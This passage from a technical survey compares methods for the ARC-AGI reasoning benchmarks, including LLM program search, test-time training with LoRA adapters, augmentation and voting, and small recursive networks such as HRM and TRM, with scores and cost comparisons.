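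The best evidence on how the gain depends on the model comes from the AI company Imbue, which ran one system on three models. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a search over Python programs much like Berman's first. The model is shown which cells the parent program got wrong and given a random instruction, either to make a small change or to rethink the rule completely. On the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, the search raised the score of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 from 12.1% to 34.0%, Gemini 3 Flash from 34.0% to 61.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.1% to 95.1%.

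Imbue attributes the strongest model's smaller gain to saturation, since that model had little room to improve. However, the search repaired about 25% of Kimi K2.5's failures, 42% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 59% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Search therefore seems to work better with a stronger model, although the comparison covers only three models and Imbue measured the scores itself on published tasks.

### Land: many views of a puzzle and a judge

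Land's system collects up to 29 independent attempts per test input instead of using a shared loop. Most come from GPT-5.2, with some from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. In eight attempts the model works from text, in ten it works from an image of the puzzle, and in eleven it writes code. If the first eight attempts mostly agree, the system stops. It stopped at this point on 37 of the 167 public test inputs and got 36 of them right.

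Three instances of GPT-5.2 act as judges to make the final choice. Each reads all the attempts, with their full reasoning, and names a first choice, worth two points, and a second, worth one. The two grids with the most points become the submission. Land wanted an alternative to voting because, on the hardest puzzles, most attempts often make the same mistake. On one such puzzle, 12 attempts produced the same wrong grid, eight produced another wrong grid, and only one was right. The judges identified that the attempts differed only in how they treated the edge of the grid, and used the two guesses to cover both readings.

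Because Land published the full record of his run on the public tasks, it shows how much was lost in finding answers and how much in picking them:

| | Test inputs (of 167) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt was right | 144 | 86.2% |
| The system submitted a right answer | 128 | 76.6% |
| A majority vote would have submitted one | 120 | 71.9% |

The judges recovered seven correct answers that a vote would have missed, and in another case combined several wrong attempts into a correct grid. They still passed over a correct answer 17 times. Judging accounted for only 13% of the cost.

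On the semi-private tasks, the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% at $1.90, so the system gained 20 points at about 20 times the cost. Land blames failed calls to OpenAI's servers for much of the expense, since the public run cost half as much. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31%, but Land's comparison lists it at 54.0%, which is the score of Poetiq's system.

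Land's experience with prompts was the opposite of Greenblatt's. Step-by-step templates, hints about symmetry and strict output formats all made results on the hardest puzzles worse, though he gives no scores for these trials. In his final prompt he told the model little more than that the grids follow a rule. He suspects that detailed instructions use up the model's effort and make the attempts too similar. The two experiences probably differed because GPT-4o had to be shown how to reason through a puzzle, whereas the models of late 2025 had learned to do so in training.

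The table puts the systems side by side. The figures for the model alone in the first two rows allow only one guess.

| System | Model | Tasks | Model alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 5% | 43% |
| Berman, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 14% | 53.6% |
| Berman, 2025 | Grok 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 16% or less | 29.4% |
| Poetiq, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 31% | 54% |
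| Land, 2026 | mostly GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 52.9% | 72.9% |
| Imbue, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-2, public | 88.1% | 95.1% |

### Programs that pass every demonstration and fail the test

All the systems that write code check their programs against the demonstrations, but this is a weak check. Any number of programs can fit three pairs of grids, and most of them give a wrong answer on the test input. The crudest programs just store the demonstration outputs and print them. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, estimates that 5 to 20% of the programs its models wrote contained answers hard-coded in this way.

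More often, the program contains a real rule that is too narrow. Imbue's example is a puzzle in which every demonstration has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test input has a yellow line, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A person quickly sees that neither the colour nor the side matters. A program that searches for a red line solves every demonstration but fails both tests. Further revision won't help, because the feedback contains no error to correct.

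Imbue's remedy was to score programs on more than correctness. Agreement with the demonstrations makes up 90% of a program's score. Another 7% comes from a model's estimate of how well the program would generalise to the test inputs, which are visible, unlike their answers. The last 3% rewards short code with few fixed numbers and colours. Among programs that passed all the demonstrations, Imbue found that simpler ones were slightly more likely to be right on the test.

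Judges have the same problem. In one of Land's puzzles, water flows straight down in every demonstration, but walls block it in the test input. A few attempts handled the walls correctly, but the judges discarded them as outliers.

### Rules that are awkward to code

Berman switched from Python to English because he thought Python was a poor fit for ARC-AGI-2, and some evidence supports this. One member of the Trelis project wrote a program for an evaluation task by hand and found it much harder than solving the puzzle. In Land's run, seven of ten attempts from images solved a puzzle that involves enlarging a small region, while all eleven attempts in code failed.

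But Land also had a puzzle that only code could solve, and later results suggest that Python was never the main obstacle. A strong enough model can usually write programs even for rules that are awkward to code. Eric Pang also used Grok 4, but had it write Python and added a growing library of reusable programs. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), his system scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2, both within four points of Berman's scores with English. Imbue tried evolving English descriptions alone, but this cost far more and brought no significant gain, and its 95.1% came from Python programs.

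### A failed attempt with a small model

The method does little for a weak model, as the Trelis project shows. Two people spent about three months trying to solve ARC-AGI-2 with Python programs under contest conditions (12 hours on four modest graphics processors). Their best entry used a model with 14 billion parameters that other researchers had already fine-tuned to write ARC programs. It sampled 64 programs and 32 revisions per task and scored 1.67%, or two tasks out of 120.

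Besides the model's size, the two had trouble collecting training examples. They had spent thousands of dollars sampling from stronger models, including GPT-5, but got fully correct programs for only eight of the 120 public evaluation tasks. Imbue later solved most of the same tasks with Python, using newer models.

Revision, the most valuable part of Greenblatt's method, did not help Trelis, because sampling the same number of new programs always worked at least as well. A developer of the model Trelis had used told them that even on ARC-AGI-1, revision had needed models larger than 14 billion parameters. Presumably a small model often can't identify the cause of a mistake even when it is shown the mistake. Trelis adds that revision helps only after the gains from sampling have begun to level off, which may take hundreds or thousands of programs per task, more than the contest hardware could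 produce.

The two had also planned to fine-tune the model during the contest on the programs that worked, then sample again. They dropped this plan because the training raised pass@1 but hardly changed pass@1000. It made rare correct answers more common, but the first round of sampling had already found them.

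## How do fine-tuning and test-time training work on ARC, and what did they reach?

Greenblatt, Berman and Land used large commercial models whose weights they could not change. Contestants in the ARC competitions had to run their programs offline on modest hardware, which ruled out large models, but they were free to train a small open one. Those with the best entries in 2024 and 2025 trained their models twice, first on a large stock of ARC-like puzzles and then during the test, on each puzzle's demonstration pairs just before the model answered it. This second step is usually called test-time training.

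Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, who competed as MindsAI, were the first to make test-time training work on ARC. *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) reports scores on the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. After fine-tuning on practice puzzles alone, their main model solved 5%. It solved 13% when it also answered rotated and reflected copies of each puzzle and they took the most frequent answer, and 39% when they also trained it on each puzzle's demonstrations. These 2.6-fold and threefold gains look large partly because the model started at only five puzzles. A later version reached 58%, the best private score of 2024.

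### The stock of practice puzzles

The 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 are too few to fine-tune a model on, so researchers generated more examples for them. Michael Hodel wrote a program for each task that can generate any number of new grid pairs following that task's rule. His dataset, re-arc, covers only the rules in the original 400 tasks.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, also generated new rules, for a family of systems they call BARC. They wrote code by hand for 100 training tasks, later 160. Each of these "seeds" has an English description of the puzzle, a function that turns an input grid into its output, and a function that generates random input grids. The input function matters because most rules make sense only on certain grids; reflecting shapes across a line, for example, requires a grid with a line. GPT-4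 then recombined the descriptions into new ones, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini wrote both functions for each new description, and running the code produced the grids. This process yielded 200,000 puzzles from the 160 seeds, and material from other sources brought the total to 400,000. Scores kept rising as more generated puzzles were added, but adding more seeds soon stopped helping.

This is close to the mass production of puzzles that Chollet objected to in June 2024. Li and colleagues reply that their real training data are the 160 seeds and that the rest is a kind of rehearsal. That reply omits GPT-4's contribution. The model that learned to write programs scored 19% when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, up from 11% with GPT-4o-mini, so some of GPT-4's knowledge evidently reached the trained model through the puzzles.

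Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), a team called the ARChitects, give a better answer to Chollet's objection in *Boosting Performance on ARC is a Matter of Perspective*. They fine-tuned on re-arc alone to keep lookalikes of the evaluation tasks out of the training data, and still reached 71.6% on the public evaluation tasks. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write more than 6,000 puzzle generators, but their system did better without them. Training on newly invented rules was therefore not necessary, at least on ARC-AGI-1.

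The ARChitects started from an NVIDIA base model with 8 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64, which made every grid cell one token. An ordinary vocabulary merges neighbouring digits into one token, which obscures the boundaries between cells.

### What three demonstrations yield

Suppose a puzzle has three demonstration pairs, A, B and C. The output for the test input is unknown, but the outputs of A, B and C are known, and the solver can build practice puzzles out of them:

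1. Leave one pair out and treat it as the test, with the other two as demonstrations. This gives 3 small puzzles with known answers.
2. Present the two remaining demonstrations in either order, which makes 6.
3. Show each puzzle in all eight orientations that rotation and reflection allow, which makes 48.
4. Keep black as the background and shuffle the other nine colours. There are 362,880 ways to do this, so the total is about 17.4 million.

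Nobody trains on all of them. Akyürek and colleagues used at most 250 per puzzle and went through them twice, while the ARChitects trained for 64 steps, each on one random example.

The augmented versions need not follow the original rule. In the puzzle where coloured cells fall to the floor, for example, a quarter turn makes them slide sideways. The turned puzzle is still consistent, and the computer gets its answer by turning the known answer. Because all 17.4 million versions come from the same three pairs, they can't resolve an ambiguity in those pairs. They mainly stop the model from memorising the three grids, which it could otherwise do within a few steps.

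### The training loss

The model reads the puzzle as text and assigns a probability to each cell of an output grid, given everything before it. The probability of a whole grid, *P*, is the product of these. For a practice puzzle with demonstrations (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*_K, *y*_K), a test input *x* and its known output *y*, training adjusts the weights θ to make this loss small:

L(θ) = − Σ_{k=2}^{K} log P_θ(*y*_k | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*_{k−1}, *y*_{k−1}, *x*_k) − log P_θ(*y* | *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*_K, *y*_K, *x*)

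The last term rewards the model for predicting the test output, and the sum rewards it for predicting each demonstration output from the pairs before it. The sum starts at 2 because the model needs one complete pair before it can infer the rule. In the small puzzle that leaves out C, the model has to predict B's output from A, and C's output from A and B. The full loss is the total over all practice puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues and the ARChitects both used this loss for initial fine-tuning and test-time training.

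Akyürek and colleagues tested the design with a small model on 80 public evaluation tasks. Test-time training raised the number solved from 5 to 29. (The paper sometimes prints these figures as percentages, but its arithmetic is correct only if they are task counts.) The model solved 16 fewer tasks without the rotations and other transformations, 11 fewer when it trained on each pair without the others in context, and about three fewer when the loss omitted the demonstration terms. The 11-task drop suggests that the model largely learns how to infer the puzzle's rule from examples, since training on isolated pairs would teach the same mapping.

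### A small adapter for each puzzle

Retraining all 8 billion weights for every puzzle would be slow and take a great deal of memory. MindsAI did update every weight, but its model was far smaller. Most other teams used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapted model uses

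*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

up to a fixed scaling factor, where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. Only *A* and *B* change during training. For a matrix with *d* = 4,096 and the rank *r* = 32 that the ARChitects chose, that means 262,144 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6%. Test-time training took them 51 seconds per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. Afterwards the program throws the adapter away and starts the next puzzle from the same fine-tuned model.

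Training one adapter on all the tasks would take even less compute, but in the test on 80 tasks it solved seven fewer than separate adapters did. ARC tasks all look alike on the surface, so the model can't easily tell which rule belongs to which task, and what it learns from one interferes with what it learns from another. The ARChitects trained on many hidden tasks at once in the 2024 contest and switched to one adapter per task in 2025.

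### From many answers to two

A model that draws the output grid directly produces no program to test on the demonstrations, so these systems look for agreement among its answers. The model answers the puzzle in several orientations and colourings, and the software undoes each transformation and compares the resulting grids. Agreement is evidence of a correct answer because a reasonably good model makes different mistakes in different views but repeats the right grid. Cole and Osman count how often each grid appears. Akyürek and colleagues vote in two rounds, picking the three most frequent grids within each orientation and then the two most frequent overall.

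The ARChitects replaced the count with probabilities. Their software takes every candidate grid *s* that has come up in any view, transforms both the puzzle *p* and the candidate in *m* ways, written φ₁ to φ_m, and asks the model how likely the candidate is each time. The score is the product:

score(*s*) = Π_{j=1}^{m} P_θ(φ_j(*s*) | φ_j(*p*))

Multiplying punishes a grid that looks wrong from even one angle. Here are two candidates with invented probabilities:

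| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | View 4 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid X | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.0030 |
| Grid Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.0081 |

Selecting by the average would give X, while selecting by the product gives Y. With the same candidates, selecting by the product solved 71.6% of the public evaluation tasks, compared with 66.6% for the average.

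The model's answers differ between views because it writes a grid from the top left to the bottom right and can't go back. In the falling-cells puzzle, it has to leave the correct cells empty at the top before it has drawn the pile below. When the puzzle is turned upside down, it draws the pile first, which is easier.

There is also a theorem behind the product, which the ARChitects take from earlier work by Geoffrey Hinton. Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by its *m*-th root, the geometric mean. Let *P*_j be the model's probabilities in view *j*, *P*\* the true ones, and *P̄* the geometric mean, divided by a constant *Z* so that it sums to 1. With KL as the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another,

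KL(*P*\* ‖ *P̄*) = (1/*m*) Σ_j KL(*P*\* ‖ *P*_j) + log *Z*, where log *Z* ≤ 0.

So the combination is never further from the truth than the views are on average, and its advantage over that average grows as the views disagree more. It may still be worse than the best single view, but the solver can't tell which view that is.

The ARChitects used a depth-first search instead of random sampling to find candidate grids. The search extends a partial grid cell by cell, drops it as soon as its probability falls below a threshold, and goes back to try the next option. With a threshold of 9%, no view can produce more than 11 grids, since probabilities sum to 1. At this threshold, the search found the right grid for 76.0% of the puzzles in nine and a half hours. Drawing four random samples per view found it for 77.3%, but took almost 40 hours. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% raised the share found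 to 83.5%, but the final score only rose from 71.6% to 71.8%, because it was harder to pick the right grid from about 85 candidates than from nine.

### How much each step added

The ARChitects' paper adds the steps one at a time on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two guesses throughout:

| | Llama, 3 billion parameters | NVIDIA model, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on re-arc only | 14.9% | 18.3% |
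| + test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + candidates from 16 views | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + ranking by the product | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + depth-first search | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Test-time training gave the largest single gain, about 26 points for either model, and using many views gave most of the rest. Akyürek and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model also started from 18.3% and reached 47.1% with test-time training and voting. Training on practice puzzles was therefore not enough on its own, but it does seem to have made test-time training more effective. Cole and Osman compared their fully fine-tuned model with a larger one that had seen only about a tenth of the practice data. The larger model scored higher without test-time training (10% against 5%) but lower with it (26% against 39%).

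The ARChitects scored 71.6%, at a cost of about two cents per puzzle. The average online worker scored 60% on the same tasks. But the tasks had been public since 2019.

The gain was smaller outside ARC. Akyürek and colleagues tried test-time training on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, with ten solved examples for each. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 50.5% with the examples in its prompt and 57.8% after training on them. This experiment used no practice puzzles or rotations, and the model already did fairly well. It gained most on tasks with a strict hidden pattern, such as completing sequences of brackets, and got worse at evaluating Boolean expressions, which takes step-by-step calculation. Unlike on ARC, a shared adapter worked better than separate ones, because the instructions identify the task.

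### Drawing grids or writing programs

To compare two ways of solving ARC puzzles, Li and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same puzzles either to output the answer grid directly or to write a program that produces it. With their largest training set, the program-writing model solved 38% of the public evaluation tasks, using 20,000 sampled programs per task. The direct-output model solved 29% alone and 43% with test-time training and a ranking of its answers across different views of each puzzle.

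The program-writing models and the drawing models mostly solved different puzzles. Chance can't explain this, because when the researchers retrained both kinds from different random starting points, each kept solving much the same puzzles as before. The program-writing models were better at counting and at combining several operations, while the drawing models were better at judging shape, such as whether something is wider than it is tall. All the models did worse than people on the puzzles people found easiest, and better than people on the puzzles people found hardest.

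BARC's program writer and grid drawer are simple to combine because a program can be checked. The combined system, which uses a program if one reproduces every demonstration and otherwise draws the grid, scored 56.75%. Akyürek and colleagues then applied their own, more elaborate test-time training to the grid drawer, which raised its score to 53.0% and the combined system's to 61.9%. The training also made the drawer more similar to the program writer, so that it solved 73.5% of the puzzles the program writer could solve, up from 42.2%.

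### SOAR: learning from failed programs

A model that writes programs gets little to train on if it keeps only its successes, because it has none on the hardest puzzles. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) turn the failures into training data with a method called hindsight relabelling. Every program that runs is a correct solution to the puzzle whose outputs it produces. Suppose a model tries the falling-cells puzzle and writes a program that copies every coloured cell into the bottom row. The program is wrong for this puzzle, but if its own outputs replace the official ones, it becomes a worked solution to a different, valid puzzle.

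The SOAR system alternates between search and training. For each of the 400 public training tasks, it samples 3,000 programs and makes 3,000 revisions, much as Greenblatt did. It then fine-tunes the model on a selection of relabelled programs and successful revisions, and searches again with the improved model. After four rounds on the training tasks, it runs two more on the evaluation tasks. The answers to those tasks are unavailable to it, so it selects training examples by how well the programs fit the demonstrations.

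These are scores on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, for three of the five models:

| | Search only | Trained on its own attempts | Trained on all five models' attempts | + training on the evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 14.3% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.3% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| Mistral Large, 123 billion | 26.3% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |

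The largest gain for these three models came from sharing training programs, although the paper presents SOAR as self-improvement. The largest model gained nearly as much as a small one, so variety in the programs probably helped, and not only small models copying larger ones. Training on the evaluation tasks added only three to five points, which fits the small benefit Trelis saw from the same kind of training.

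The 52% usually quoted for SOAR comes from a vote over the programs of all five models, and no single model scored above 45.5%. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues describe the 52% as the size of an improvement, but it is the final score.

### Lower scores on hidden tasks

Most of the results so far are for public tasks. The ARChitects won the 2024 contest with 53.5% on the private ones, and a late entry that didn't count reached 56.5%, according to their write-up on the site of their sponsor, the cloud company Lambda. Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, give 72.5% for the same system on 100 public tasks. Other systems show how unusual such a drop was:

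| System on ARC-AGI-1 | Weights | Public evaluation | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARC, reduced version | trained | 36.5% | 19% (private) |
| Akyürek and colleagues with BARC | trained | 61.9% | 47.5% (semi-private) |
| ARChitects, late entry | trained | 72.5% | 56.5% (private) |
| Greenblatt | fixed | 42% | 43% (semi-private) |
| Berman, 2024 | fixed | 58.5% | 53.6% (semi-private) |

The hidden tasks were harder, which must explain part of the drop. But the three trained systems lost between 14 and 18 points, while Greenblatt's and Berman's systems lost at most five on the same tasks. With 100 hidden tasks, each score has a standard error of about five points, so a single comparison is weak evidence. The overall pattern still suggests that the trained systems had become somewhat fitted to the public tasks. Akyürek and colleagues say that they chose settings such as the learning rate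 on 80 of the public tasks and that this may have inflated their results.

BARC's full system also needed more compute than the contest machines could provide, so the team dropped test-time training and cut the number of programs from 20,000 to a few hundred. The 56.75% and 19% scores therefore come from different systems, and the table gives the fair comparison.

### ARC-AGI-2

The 2025 competition used the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, and the same methods scored far lower:

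| Team | ARC-AGI-1, private (2024) | ARC-AGI-2, private (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC | did not compete | 24.03% |
| ARChitects | 53.5% | 16.53% |
| MindsAI | 58% | 12.64% |

NVARC was a team of two, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chip company NVIDIA. The contest allowed about three minutes per puzzle, too little for long chains of reasoning, so they did the reasoning beforehand. As NVIDIA describes it, larger open models broke puzzles down into concepts and built new ones in stages, so that a small model only had to recognise patterns and adapt them. *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025* lists 103,000 synthetic puzzles, which augmentation turned into 3.2 million. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model with 4 billion parameters, using an improved version of the ARChitects' method, and added a small network that needs no pretrained language model. The system cost 20 cents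 per puzzle, and other teams fine-tuned its model further in 2026. Its language model was half the size of the ARChitects' and used much the same method, so the synthetic puzzles are the most likely reason for its lead. Training on newly invented rules had made little difference on ARC-AGI-1 but seems to have helped on ARC-AGI-2.

Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues reached 27.08% on the semi-private tasks with a model of only about 200 million parameters. Their first entry had scored 3.75%. Their score rose from 7% to 12% after they noticed that their program was processing only half of the hidden tasks. Most of the other gains came from longer and more varied training, for instance on grids read in a snaking order instead of row by row. They looked at the leaderboard score when choosing each improvement, so the final figure is probably a little high.

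Systems that write programs did worse. Trelis scored 1.67%, a result that came partly from an attempt to extend SOAR to ARC-AGI-2. Barbadillo (2025) found in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* that search with test-time training beat search alone for the same number of programs, but his system solved none of the private tasks.

For comparison, the average participant in the human study solved about half of the semi-private tasks. Scores are probably lower than on ARC-AGI-1 for several reasons. Many of the new puzzles combine rules, and Li and colleagues had already found that drawing grids works best when a puzzle contains a single idea. The grids are also larger on average, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each cell right 99.9% of the time completes a 100-cell grid without error about 90% of the time, but a 900-cell grid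 only about 40% of the time.

The ARChitects' improved version of their 2024 system scored at most 16.94% on the contest leaderboard. It failed especially on puzzles where the solver has to try something and see how the whole grid develops, which the team blamed on the model's inability to reconsider. They replaced it with a masked diffusion model, which fills in all the cells at once and then revises its draft, in this case about a hundred times. Given the correct grid size, the new model solved 30.5% of the public evaluation tasks. A second model predicted the size correctly 85% of the time, so the team expected a score of about 26%. The system scored 21.67% on the leaderboard, a shortfall the team attributed to overfitting, and 16.53% on the private tasks, as shown in the table.

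## How well do small networks do without a pretrained model?

The ARChitects, NVARC and MindsAI all started from pretrained language models, so their scores reflect both the pretraining and what the teams added. As a control, a few researchers have trained networks from random weights on ARC puzzles alone. If such a network scores 45%, then that score does not require a pretrained model, although a pretrained model may reach the same score in a different way and on different puzzles.

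### Refining a draft

The best-known of these networks is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal. It has two layers and about 7 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the ARChitects' model. It works with the input grid *x*, a draft of the answer *y*, and a hidden state *z*, a block of numbers that serves as working notes. One small network *f* updates both the notes and the draft:

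1. Update the notes six times: *z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*).
2. Update the draft once: *y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*).
3. Go through steps 1 and 2 three times in all. This makes one improvement step.
4. Keep *y* and *z* and start the next improvement step, up to a maximum of 16.

One improvement step runs the data through 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, and 16 steps run it through 672, so the network gets the depth of a very large model with far fewer weights. Unlike a language model that writes a grid one cell at a time, it predicts every cell at once and can change any of them later.

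During training, the program compares the draft with the correct grid after every improvement step and adjusts the weights each time, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it receives. This idea came from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient published in June 2025. HRM has 27 million parameters in two networks, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, and its designers justified this hierarchy by analogy with the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the hierarchy and got better results. These are scores on the public evaluation tasks, with two guesses:

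| | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that answers in one go | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |

HRM's score attracted much attention, and ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* investigates what produced it. The hierarchy contributed little, since an ordinary transformer (the standard architecture of language models) of the same size and in the same training setup came within about five points of HRM. Repeated refinement mattered much more, and training with it roughly doubled accuracy, from 19% to 39%. Most of the benefit came from refining during training. A network trained with 16 rounds of refinement but answering after only one still beat a network trained with one round by more than 15 points.

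It is unclear why this helps. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion prevents overfitting, because a four-layer version did worse than the two-layer one at similar depth on a set of hard Sudokus, but offers no theory. A plain transformer can also reach this level without recursion. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the independent developer mvakde, describes an eight-layer one that scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Its training data were somewhat broader than TRM's, so the comparison isn't exact.

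### Where the rule is stored

When HRM and TRM answer a puzzle, they receive one input grid and an identifier, but not the puzzle's demonstrations. The identifier is equivalent to "puzzle 217, rotated once, with red and blue swapped". It points to an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns during training. For the puzzle with the falling cells, training on the demonstration pairs has to adjust this embedding and the shared weights until the identifier alone makes the network drop the cells to the floor.

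The network therefore has to train on the demonstrations of every puzzle it will be tested on, and it cannot solve puzzles introduced after training. This is test-time training without pretraining. It is legitimate because the answers to the test inputs stay out of the training data, but the result is narrower than some readers' interpretation that "a tiny network learned to reason from 1,000 puzzles".

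ARC Prize measured how much HRM learned from puzzles other than the ones it was tested on. The original network had trained on 960 tasks: the 400 evaluation tasks, the 400 public training tasks and 160 from ConceptARC, a similar collection. When trained on only the evaluation tasks, HRM scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full set. Training on the demonstrations from the test tasks therefore accounted for about three quarters of the score.

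The embeddings also complicate the parameter counts. TRM learns a separate one for each augmented version of each puzzle, with up to 1,000 versions per puzzle. If each embedding has 512 numbers, the width of the network, the total for ARC-AGI-1 is

960 × 1,000 × 512 ≈ 490 million,

or about 70 times the advertised 7 million. For this reason mvakde calls the "7M" label misleading and would accept only "7M active" parameters, since so large a table of learned numbers makes the system more like a lookup table. This is a fair objection. The network uses only one of these embeddings for any given answer, so 7 million is a reasonable measure of the computation but not of how much the system stores.

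CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, uses the least outside data. It trains a new network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle, from random weights, on that puzzle alone. It is based on the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of them. For example, the rule "coloured cells fall" is shorter than a list of where every cell ends up. According to ARC Prize, the system solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. Chollet and colleagues report 20 to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, with the upper end presumably for the easier training tasks, and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

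The plain transformer also dropped to 20% when mvakde trained it on each task separately. Two quite different designs have thus solved about a fifth of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks by training only on each task's few demonstrations.

### What the designers put in

Even before training, a network's architecture reflects its designer's assumptions. A language model normally numbers the cells of a grid in one line, so in a grid 30 cells wide, the cell directly below another is 30 places away, and the model has to learn that the two are neighbours. mvakde's transformer instead gives each cell three coordinates. Switching to ordinary numbering cut its score from 44% to 24%, and removing the task embeddings had the same effect. Other architectural choices have less predictable effects. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that replacing TRM's attention layers with a simpler component raised its Sudoku score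 from 74.7% to 87.4% but cut its ARC-AGI-1 score from 44.6% to 29.6%.

Augmentation also supplies knowledge. Rotated and recoloured copies teach the network that a puzzle still makes sense after it is turned or its colours change, which people take for granted. HRM depended heavily on such copies, although ARC Prize found that 300 per puzzle did nearly as well as 1,000, and that 30 came within 4% of the best result. The 44% model uses both augmentation and built-in assumptions about grids, which mvakde considers forms of cheating on a test of learning from little data.

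In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026) built in the most knowledge about images and got the highest score. Their system, Vision ARC, places each grid on a larger canvas and treats the puzzle as turning one picture into another, using a standard image-recognition network. They trained it from scratch on ARC data, then again on each test puzzle's demonstrations. It reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, level with the 60% that LeGris and colleagues measured for the average online worker. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that such image-based systems do best when they combine several networks and use more computation at test time.

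"ARC data" can also include more than the original puzzles. *LoopViT* (2026) reports that an image network with 11.2 million parameters beat a combination of networks with 73 million. Following earlier image-based work, it added samples from Hodel's hand-written re-arc generators to the training set.

### How much pretraining adds on ARC-AGI-1

*Less is More* reports that TRM outscores most commercial language models with less than 0.01% of their parameters. The comparison favours TRM in two ways. TRM trained on the demonstrations of the test puzzles, while the language models received them only in a prompt. TRM's score is also for the public tasks, while the language models' leaderboard scores are for the semi-private ones.

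HRM's results show how much the choice between public and semi-private tasks can matter. HRM scored 40.3% on the public tasks, above OpenAI's o3-mini (34.5%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.0%). On the semi-private tasks, ARC Prize measured 32%, below both. ARC Prize considered a drop of this size to be at the high end of normal variation and saw no sign of severe overfitting.

A comparison with the ARChitects is fairer, because they also trained on each puzzle's demonstrations and combined answers from many views:

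| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | one puzzle at a time | 20% |
| HRM, reduced | evaluation tasks' demonstrations | 31% |
| HRM | the same and 560 other tasks | 41% |
| mvakde's transformer | ARC tasks and ConceptARC | 44% |
| TRM | ARC tasks and ConceptARC | 44.6% |
| Vision ARC | ARC data | 60.4% |
| ARChitects | pretraining on text, then re-arc and the demonstrations | 71.6% |

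Vision ARC scored within about 11 points of the ARChitects without any pretraining on text. The two systems also differ in architecture, computation and how they choose answers, so the gap is not an exact measure of the value of pretraining. But the result suggests that a network without text pretraining can reach most of the ARChitects' score. It also weakens the case for treating scores of 40 or 50% on these tasks as evidence of a language model's knowledge.

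Small networks, like pretrained ones, can get most of their score from test-time training and voting. N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* lists a transformer with 50 million parameters that solved 9.0% of the public evaluation tasks when it gave one answer per task without these steps. It solved 47.75% after test-time training and voting across 128 augmented versions of each puzzle. The ARChitects' larger model had a better start from pretraining and went from 18.3% to 71.6%.

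The public tasks are in one respect a more reliable test of these networks than of commercial models, because a network that starts from random weights can't have learned the answers from GitHub during pretraining. Its designer may still have tuned it to the public tasks by trying many settings and keeping the best.

### ARC-AGI-2

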